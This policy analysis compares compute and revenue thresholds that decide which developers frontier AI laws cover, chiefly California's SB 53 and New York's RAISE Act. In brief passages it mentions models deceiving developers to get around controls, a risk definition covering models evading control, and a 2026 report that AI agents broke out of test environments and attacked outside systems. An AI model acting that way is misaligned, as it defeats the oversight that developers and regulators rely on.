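# Size and compute thresholds that exempt small developers from frontier AI laws

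## What coverage thresholds measure and why laws use them

Laws on frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, cover only some developers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each set a coverage threshold, a measurable cutoff that determines whether the law applies. Some thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Others are based on the developer's annual revenue, and bills before the US Congress in 2026 use a company's spending on AI development. Developers below the threshold, including most startups and university laboratories, have no duties under that law or only its lightest ones.

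Within one country, exempting small developers is mainly a question of who should bear the burden of regulation. The exemption also matters when a state promises a rival what will or will not happen with AI on its territory. If the state regulates only its largest developers, what it can promise about the others depends first on who they are, and therefore on what the threshold measures and where it is set.

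### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. One NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, runs at up to 312 trillion operations per second, and a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the US state laws, would take ten thousand such chips about a year at full speed. The two quantities are easy to confuse, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly defines the FLOP in these thresholds as operations per second.

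For a language model, the standard estimate of the total is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active on each token, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

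DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient historical example. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its design, a mixture of experts, sends each token through only part of the network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the active part at 37 billion parameters, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens. So:

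6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's line of 10^25 and about a thirtieth of 10^26.

For DeepSeek-V3, N should be the number of active parameters, since inactive parameters add no computation. Using the full 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and put the model well over the EU threshold. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models state the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models, which use every parameter on every token.

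The Commission also accepts an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by seconds of use, peak speed and average utilisation. *LLMs4All* reports 2,048 chips running for 55 days. To reach the total above, each chip would have had to sustain roughly 340 trillion operations per second, which is plausible for a chip one generation newer than the A100. A regulator with a data centre's records could run the same check.

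Deciding what belongs in the total is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% and rarely more than 14%. They wrote before reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the 1% figure may no longer hold. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Commission counts them too, along with the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, and it allows a 30% error in the total. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A small developer can therefore gain capability that its own total does not reflect.

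### What each kind of line stands in for

In June 2025 a working group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its chapter on scoping sorts thresholds by what they attach to: the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its impact on the world. Such lines are routine in other fields. US bank regulators give extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and the EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with 45 million monthly users. The chapter also asks when a developer can know which side of a line it is on, and whether an outsider can check. For the six lines that AI laws and bills have used or considered, the answers are roughly these:

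| Threshold | What it stands in for | Can a developer know its status before training? | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability, and through it risk | Yes, from the plan for the run | Partly, through whoever operates the chips |
| Training cost | The developer's means; compute at current prices | Roughly, since prices move | Only with access to the accounts |
| Annual revenue | Ability to bear the cost of compliance | Yes, if the law looks at the previous year | Easily for listed companies, less so for private ones |
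| Spending on AI development | Size of the whole AI effort | Roughly, from budgets | Only if the accounts separate AI from other business |
| Measured capability | The danger itself, as far as tests detect it | No | Yes, with access to the model |
| Number of users | How many people a failure would touch | No, only after release | Partly, through whoever hosts the model |

Lawmakers have favoured compute largely because a developer knows the figure early. Companies plan large training runs closely because they tie up thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so a law can impose duties before training begins, such as securing the model's parameters against theft. A capability test comes too late to trigger that duty. *The California Report* likewise notes that it is difficult to expect developers to follow rules on training data if they learn only after release that the rules applied.

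Compute is a poor measure of danger, however. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute lowers a model's loss (its prediction error), which tends to make the model more capable, which in turn tends to make it riskier. These relationships are all loose, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as a less direct proxy for risk than capability, which is itself imperfect, and would not let compute directly decide high-stakes questions. Heim and Koessler and *The California Report* would both use compute as an easy first filter to pick out models for closer testing.

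Some definitions classify models directly by capability, without a compute filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute figure. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide, from a model's cyber capabilities, whether it is a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme, under which companies submit models voluntarily. The drawback of all these definitions is that a company planning a training run cannot be sure how the model will score. Governments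 must also decide which tests to trust.

Sources differ on how easily outsiders can verify a developer's compute use. Heim and Koessler think it is comparatively easy, because a company that rents out chips can see how much a customer used without learning how the model works. They add that such checks could support verifiable commitments between states. *The California Report* is more reserved, because an outsider can rerun a capability test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the machines. The difficulty depends largely on who owns the machines, since rented compute leaves a record with a third party, but a developer with its own data centre may hold the only record. The report also warns against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools allowed this, and researchers found widespread "null compliance", in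 which an outsider sees no sign of compliance and cannot tell whether the law required any.

Monetary thresholds measure a developer's financial resources. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, ten times the figure for 10^25, so at any given time compute and cost thresholds cover much the same training runs. But the compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so each year a fixed compute threshold costs less to reach, and a fixed dollar threshold leaves out larger runs. Training cost is also hard to calculate. At Heim and Koessler's rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $2.3 million to train, while *LLMs4All* gives $5.6 million. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a training-cost threshold of $100 million. A spending test is broader than a training-cost test because it counts a company's entire development budget.

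*The California Report* cautions against generic tests of company size, because small firms can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did, and because such tests also cover large companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed in its comments on the draft that compute combined with other metrics was preferable. The US states have since paired revenue with compute, and a developer must pass both tests to be covered. This excludes companies such as a supermarket chain with a small chatbot, but it doesn't address small firms with powerful models, because adding a revenue test can only shrink the group that a compute test alone would cover.

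Thresholds based on user numbers are hard to apply to open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek-R1, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot reliably count the people using the copies or call the copies back.

### Why laws leave small developers out

Compliance has fixed costs. Writing a safety framework, testing a model for dangerous capabilities and keeping staff ready to report incidents may take nearly as much work at a firm of thirty people as at one of three thousand. Rijo reports that OpenAI and its partners spent 5,000 hours on adversarial testing of GPT-5, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. A large company can easily absorb that expense, but it can keep a startup out of the market, which leaves the incumbents with less competition. *The California Report* names barriers to competition as a reason to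 confine duties to capital-intensive models, and the Carnegie Endowment describes SB 53's two tests as a way to spare smaller companies and less capable systems.

Academic laboratories are in an even worse position because they seldom have product revenue to pay for compliance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on the subject by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for any exemption to be clearly defined, so that universities and small firms would not face a heavy burden for models that it said would probably add very little to the total risk.

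Regulators also have limited capacity to review what covered developers submit. According to Rijo, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025. That October, the Carnegie Endowment, citing outside analysts, reported that only a few models exceeded 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore reduced the number of covered models from dozens to a handful, but the reduction is temporary. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, a pace at which it increases tenfold in about twenty months.

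These reasons do not all support the same exemption. Fixed costs and competition favour a revenue threshold. Concern for research favours an exemption by type of institution, and a regulator with few staff will welcome any threshold that limits how many developers it must oversee. All of these reasons depend on a forecast that exempt developers will add little risk, and lawmakers themselves have hedged that forecast. In the findings of California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators accept that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. A rival state will care much more about whether the forecast holds than about a Californian startup's compliance costs.

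### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing potential "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses (Federal Register, 2023). The requirement applied regardless of a company's revenue and covered its training plans, who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them, and the results of adversarial tests.

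It left the Secretary to define which models were covered and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The thousandfold gap suggests that the drafters did not expect one figure to suit every field. Owners also had to report any single-site computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that capacity, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

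Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but lawmakers kept using its compute threshold. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in US bills back to the order. The figure was interim, and a cabinet secretary was supposed to revise it. Within two years it was the threshold in California's statute, although *The California Report* had urged lawmakers to include ways to change both the value and the metric.

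## California's SB 53: a compute line and a revenue line

California was the first US state to put the 10^26-operation threshold into a statute. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and its duties began on January 1, 2026. The Act divides developers into three groups. Developers that have never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations have no duties. Those above that threshold are frontier developers and have a few light duties. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue are large frontier developers, which have many more duties and are the only developers the state can fine under the Act.

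### Who counts as a frontier developer

The enacted text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations matters because chips can do part of the training in whole-number arithmetic, which a developer might otherwise leave out of the count.

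The Act's generality requirement excludes most specialised models, whatever their size. California also did not adopt the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's executive order set for models trained on biological data, so a model that only designs proteins will usually fall outside the Act.

The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then spends 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage crosses the line on its own, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. The statute does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts.

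SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A developer therefore gains that status when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute line. But SB 53 imposes few obligations at that point, and a frontier developer below the revenue line does not have to publish any documents until it releases the model.

A further clause settles the position of people who build on someone else's model. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, enough compute of their own to pass 10^26. Three invented cases show the effect:

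- A startup downloads an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^24. The result is still a frontier model, but the startup has used a hundredth of the threshold amount and is not a frontier developer.
- A startup takes another company's model of 6 × 10^25 and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own training. On a plain reading the result is a frontier model, since the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Neither company has used that much, so the model has no frontier developer at all.
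- A company adds 1.2 × 10^26 operations to someone else's model. It is a frontier developer, whatever the original model cost to train.

The clause protects the many businesses that adapt models for their own use, which is sensible as long as adaptation costs little and is mostly harmless. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, using far fewer than 10^26 operations. The original developer reports only on versions it releases itself, so nobody has to publish anything about the altered copy.

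The compute clause also has a small gap. It counts only the compute a person has used, while the revenue test includes a developer's affiliates. Two subsidiaries of one group could in theory train a model in succession and each stay under the compute threshold. A court might well reject that reading, because the Act directs courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes.

### The revenue test and its delay

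A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with no sales is therefore large if its parent company had revenues above $500 million. The Act doesn't define control or set a percentage of shares for it, but an outside investor with a small stake would usually not count as an affiliate.

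Revenue is a poor guide to what a young AI company can afford. Investors' money is not revenue, so a company that has raised $5 billion and sold nothing stays below the revenue line. At the $70 million estimated earlier, such a company could rent the chips for a 10^26 run about seventy times.

The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a developer's status lags behind its revenue. A company that begins a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in March 2026 becomes a frontier developer that month. If it has no revenue in 2026, it stays in the lighter tier throughout 2027, even if it releases the model that January and takes in $600 million by December. It could release a second and a third model that year on the same terms. It would become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028. If its revenue fell to $450 million in 2028, it would return to the lighter tier in 2029.

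The delay lets a company know on January 1 which duties it will have for the next twelve months, but that is a long time given how fast training compute has been growing.

### What each tier must do

The Act's duties mostly concern catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

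| Matter | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Publish a basic transparency report | Publish the same report, with summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write one, publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Internal use of models | No duty to file anything | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, by default every three months |
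| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| False or misleading statements | Make none about catastrophic risk | Make none about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish them; tell staff their rights | The same, and run an anonymous internal channel |
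| Highest fine under the Act | None | $1 million per violation |

The Act centres on a framework in which a large frontier developer must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. In its September 11 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. Once a large developer publishes its framework, however, it must comply with it.

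Frontier developers below the revenue line have very light duties and do not have to assess catastrophic risk. Their basic transparency report covers the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Much of this would appear on an ordinary product page.

A frontier developer with little revenue may not even have to make itself known. The Act creates no register of frontier developers, and it requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Such a company could train a model with well over 10^26 operations, use it only internally, and have to report to the state only if a critical safety incident occurred. This gap is more serious than the missing framework for a government that wants to tell a rival what is going on inside its borders.

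The incident rule doesn't close this gap. Most critical safety incidents involve harm that has already happened. The theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model and no one was hurt, the developer, whatever its size, would not have to report the theft to the state. One kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

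### Who can be fined

The penalty section applies only to "a large frontier developer." Such a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. A frontier developer below the revenue line also has legal duties, but the Act provides no fine for violating them.

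*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert in the National Law Review, also describes the section's penalty as one for large frontier developers. The alert says all frontier developers must have an internal whistleblower channel, but the statute requires it only of large ones. The attorney general may have other legal routes, because the Act leaves existing rights and remedies under California law intact.

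Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue developers in both tiers for an injunction and, if they win, recover legal fees. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It therefore constrains a company with a safety team, but a startup of thirty people may have no one in such a role.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, finds enforcement weak even for the largest companies. Since the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, ARI expects the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." I think ARI's criticism applies more strongly to the lighter tier, where journalists and employees have no published framework to check the company's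 conduct against.

### Open weights and universities

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models or add extra duties for releasing them. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Anyone who posts a frontier model's parameters for download has therefore deployed it, and owes the same transparency report as a company that sells access to a closed model.

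SB 53 also has no exemption for academic research. It mentions academics and the open-source community mainly as groups for the state to consult. In practice, the cost of 10^26 operations keeps universities out. A large private university that did train such a model could fall in the heavier tier, because tuition, grants and hospital income can easily bring its gross revenue above $500 million. A well-funded startup with the same model and no sales would fall in the lighter tier.

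### How the lines moved

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated July 16, SB 1047 required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, risk assessments and outside audits. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the definition of covered models by regulation.

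Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He accepted the need for safety protocols but wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he convened the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

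SB 53 kept the compute threshold, and during the summer of 2025 legislators added a revenue threshold and then raised it. The bill did not resolve the objection to using size as a criterion.

| Version | Developers or models with the main duties | Who could change the line |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | A state board, by regulation |
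| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations | The attorney general, by regulation |
| SB 53 with the committee's July amendments | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | The attorney general, by regulation |
| SB 53 as enacted | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations |

The committee proposed the $100 million revenue threshold in July to avoid overburdening smaller startups. It also proposed yearly independent audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill no longer required the audits, the revenue threshold was $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed these changes to the concerns of the bill's opponents, who included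 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress.

The cost of compliance explains the July revenue threshold better than the September one. Large developers' duties became lighter over the summer, which weakened the case for exempting a company with $300 million in revenue, yet the exemption grew to include it. Developers with revenue below $100 million had no duties under the July amendments, but the enacted text gives every developer above 10^26 operations at least the light ones.

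The July bill would have required the attorney general to watch for signs that developers outside the main definition, such as those with fewer resources or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. If the attorney general concluded that they might, the office would have had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal, though only a new law could have brought those developers under the Act. The enacted Act contains a legislative finding that such a risk may arise, but it doesn't make any official responsible for watching for it.

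### The yearly review

The attorney general's rulemaking power gave way to a report from the California Department of Technology. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should track the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should apply to developers who are themselves at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced ones. In doing so the department has to consider:

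- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with a federal definition where this fits the Act's purposes;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the Act will cover them;
- how simple the test is to apply;
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

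These criteria are sensible for drawing a workable line, but none of them concerns the danger from developers who fall below it. The instruction to follow the frontier could push the compute figure upwards, because once many models exceed 10^26, that amount no longer marks the frontier. A model just above today's line would then fall outside the Act without having become any safer. The word "well-resourced" gives the department more room, since the term could support a test that counts investment or spending as well as revenue.

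The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form with a separate section for each definition, and they had to arrive before June 1, 2026. The department reserved the right to publish the comments with their authors' names, but its page showed none in May, while the form was still open. As of August 2026, the state's tracker of agency reports listed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

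Even after a prompt recommendation, the Legislature would have to pass a bill, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

*Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment published in November, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes the Act as meant to produce evidence, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing what they find, and public bodies checking the claims. On that view, the revenue line also determines whose evidence the state collects. Only large frontier developers provide risk assessments, so the Legislature will have little information to judge whether the smaller ones have become dangerous.

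### California's second thoughts in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that Newsom had then ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), called for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and independent testing during training, development and deployment. Taken literally, "all" would end the exemption for developers below both lines. But some of the proposals are narrower. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large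 AI systems would have to demonstrate that a model can be shut down, so California would still need some measure of size.

Several of the recommendations would restore provisions that legislators removed in 2025, including independent audits and whistleblower protection for contractors. Others go further. One, for example, would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

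The shutdown proposal would be hardest on open-weight developers, who can shut down models on their own servers but not copies on other people's machines. The same problem came up with SB 1047. Critics called its shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from FPF, a privacy think tank. Starting December 7, 2026, legislators could introduce bills based on the recommendations, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

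## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: dropped cost tests and an academic exemption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered developers based on how much they had spent on training compute. It had no revenue test, so a startup with no sales and a very expensive model would have had the same duties as Google. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replaced the cost tests with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois adopted the same thresholds in July.

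### The cost tests in the first text

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that Hochul signed in December, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

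"Compute cost" covered only the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. Developers estimated it themselves, using average published prices for cloud computing in the United States at the start of training. Such estimates can vary a good deal. The two figures given earlier for DeepSeek-V3, $2.3 million and $5.6 million, fall on either side of the $5 million line, so whether a distilled model of that size crossed it could have depended on the price used.

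The $100 million test also raised the compute threshold in practice. At the price Heim and Koessler gave in 2024, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the compute a dollar buys has kept doubling every two years, the same sum pays for about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026. Models trained with between 10^26 operations and that figure would have been outside the Act, and that range would have grown every year.

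Distillation gives a small model much of a larger one's capability at a far lower cost. Most startups that used it to copy a frontier model would have been exempt despite the distillation clause. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have produced a frontier model, but to become a large developer it would have had to spend another $94 million, enough for about sixteen more such models. The clause mattered mainly for companies that were already large developers, because it extended their duties to the smaller versions of their own best models.

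The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, objected that an open-source developer would have to assess and mitigate all potential risks from any smaller model distilled from its own. The objection had some basis, because the Act required large developers to test whether others could use a model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. But a model distilled for $5 million or less was not a frontier model. The objection better fits the bill as introduced, New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 6453*, whose distillation clause had no minimum cost.

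### What the March amendments changed

New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed the December text and substituted a new one, with most of its definitions taken from SB 53. These are the clauses that matter most for coverage:

| Clause | As signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or a model distilled from one for more than $5 million | A general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
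| Who has the main duties | Anyone who has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training them | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, counting affiliates |
| Lighter tier | None | All other frontier developers |
| Using a model in-house | Generally counts as deployment | Does not count as deployment |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
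| Theft of a model's parameters | Report within 72 hours if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report within 72 hours if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Universities | Accredited institutions anywhere, for academic research | Accredited institutions in New York, for academic research on AI models; also Empire AI |
| Sale of all rights in a model | The buyer takes over the duties | No clause |
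| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The final RAISE Act no longer has a distillation clause, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an account by a firm that tracks state legislation, also says that it leaves distilled models out. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distills a second from it with 2 × 10^25. It can release the second without a transparency report, even if the two perform equally well on tests for dangerous capabilities.

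The switch from cost to revenue matters most for a company that spends heavily on training but has little revenue. A company that spends $400 million on the final training run of a single model and has $50 million in annual revenue would have been a large developer under the December text. It would have needed a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before deploying the model, and the attorney general could have fined it up to $10 million for a first violation. Under the amended text, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. As in California, it has only the light duties, and the Act provides no fine if it ignores them.

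The difference is even greater if the company only uses the model internally. Under the December text, internal use generally counted as deployment, so the company would have needed the protocol first. Under the amended text, it would not have to publish anything, and if someone stole the model's parameters but no one was hurt, it would not have to report the theft. New York copied both gaps from California's law.

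The amendments also brought some developers under the Act. A company with $2 billion in revenue that spent $60 million training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations was outside the December text because the model had cost too little, but it is now a large frontier developer. The change of test made little difference to whether the Act covers the best-known laboratories, which have both high revenue and expensive models.

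### Who asked for the change

Governor Hochul asked for the changes to the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the memorandum she issued when she signed the Act in December. She objected that the bill put broad duties on large models without being specific enough, and said the legislature had agreed to clarify it. The firm says the changes bring New York into line with California.

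Her complaint about specificity was fair. The December text used phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", and developers had to estimate the cost that decided whether it applied to them. Revenue is easier to check, at least for listed companies, but legislators could have fixed the cost test by naming a price index or requiring developers to file their calculations. The wish to match California better explains the switch to revenue, since a company that already complies with SB 53 can reuse most of its paperwork in New York.

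According to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, a group that included technology companies, New York University and Cornell also campaigned against the bill, calling it "unworkable" in a June 2025 letter to lawmakers. From November 23 the group ran advertisements saying that the bill would stifle job growth. The bill posed little direct threat to the universities because it already exempted their academic research. How far the campaign influenced Hochul is unclear.

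Legislators had weakened the bill before it reached her. As introduced, it required annual independent audits and capped fines at 5% of a developer's compute costs for a first violation and 15% after that. For the company with the $400 million model, the maximum would have been $20 million and then $60 million.

### The academic exemption

The amended RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State, but only "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research regarding AI models. A university that trains a model for a research project is exempt, but if it then sells access to the model, the exemption probably doesn't cover that service. The Act does not define academic research, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers university projects that a company pays for.

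Under the December text, accredited colleges and universities anywhere were not large developers to the extent that they engaged in academic research. A Massachusetts university whose model runs in New York would have been exempt, but it appears that the new wording does not exempt it.

The two texts also differ on what happens when a university transfers a model to a company. Under the December text, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. This stopped a company from avoiding the Act by buying a model that a university had trained under the exemption. But the clause was easy to avoid, because a university that kept even the right to use the model in its own teaching would not have transferred full rights.

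The amended Act has no such clause, and its other definitions don't cover a buyer. A person becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations of their own, which a buyer hasn't done. A company with billions in revenue could therefore buy a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations from a New York university and release it commercially without owing a transparency report or a safety framework. The university might owe a basic report for the sale, since selling a model is unlikely to count as research. If the company had commissioned the training, the attorney general could argue that the company had initiated it and was therefore a frontier developer.

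Empire AI has a wider exemption, which does not require the work to be academic research. New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines the Empire AI consortium as a not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages a research institute at the University at Buffalo. The Central New York Business Journal lists the consortium's seven founding institutions as Cornell, Columbia, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the Flatiron Institute and the state and city university systems, and puts the state's investment at $275 million. The exemption names the consortium and the institute but not their members, so the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute and not a university, would not be exempt for models it trained on its own machines.

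The academic exemption probably changes nothing today. Even if prices have halved since Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, renting the chips for a single run of 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million. Few universities could spend that on one model. Empire AI's budget is several times larger, but it pays for a computing centre that many researchers share, and a run of that size would occupy much of the centre for a long time.

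If universities reach 10^26 operations, the exemption will protect rich private ones most. Columbia and Cornell have revenues far above $500 million, so without the exemption they would be large frontier developers with the full set of duties. Public universities may not need it, because the Act's definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests the definition excludes state bodies. If compute prices keep halving every two years, a run of 10^26 operations will cost about $9 million in 2030, which a large research grant could cover, but by then a model trained with that much compute may be well behind the frontier.

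### Registration and rulemaking in New York

The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The statement must name the developer, its New York offices, its contact people and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. They also share the cost of running the office. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

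This is registration rather than licensing, because the Act gives the office no express power to refuse a statement. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which is more than California does. The list will omit frontier developers below the revenue line, so New York will have no public record of them.

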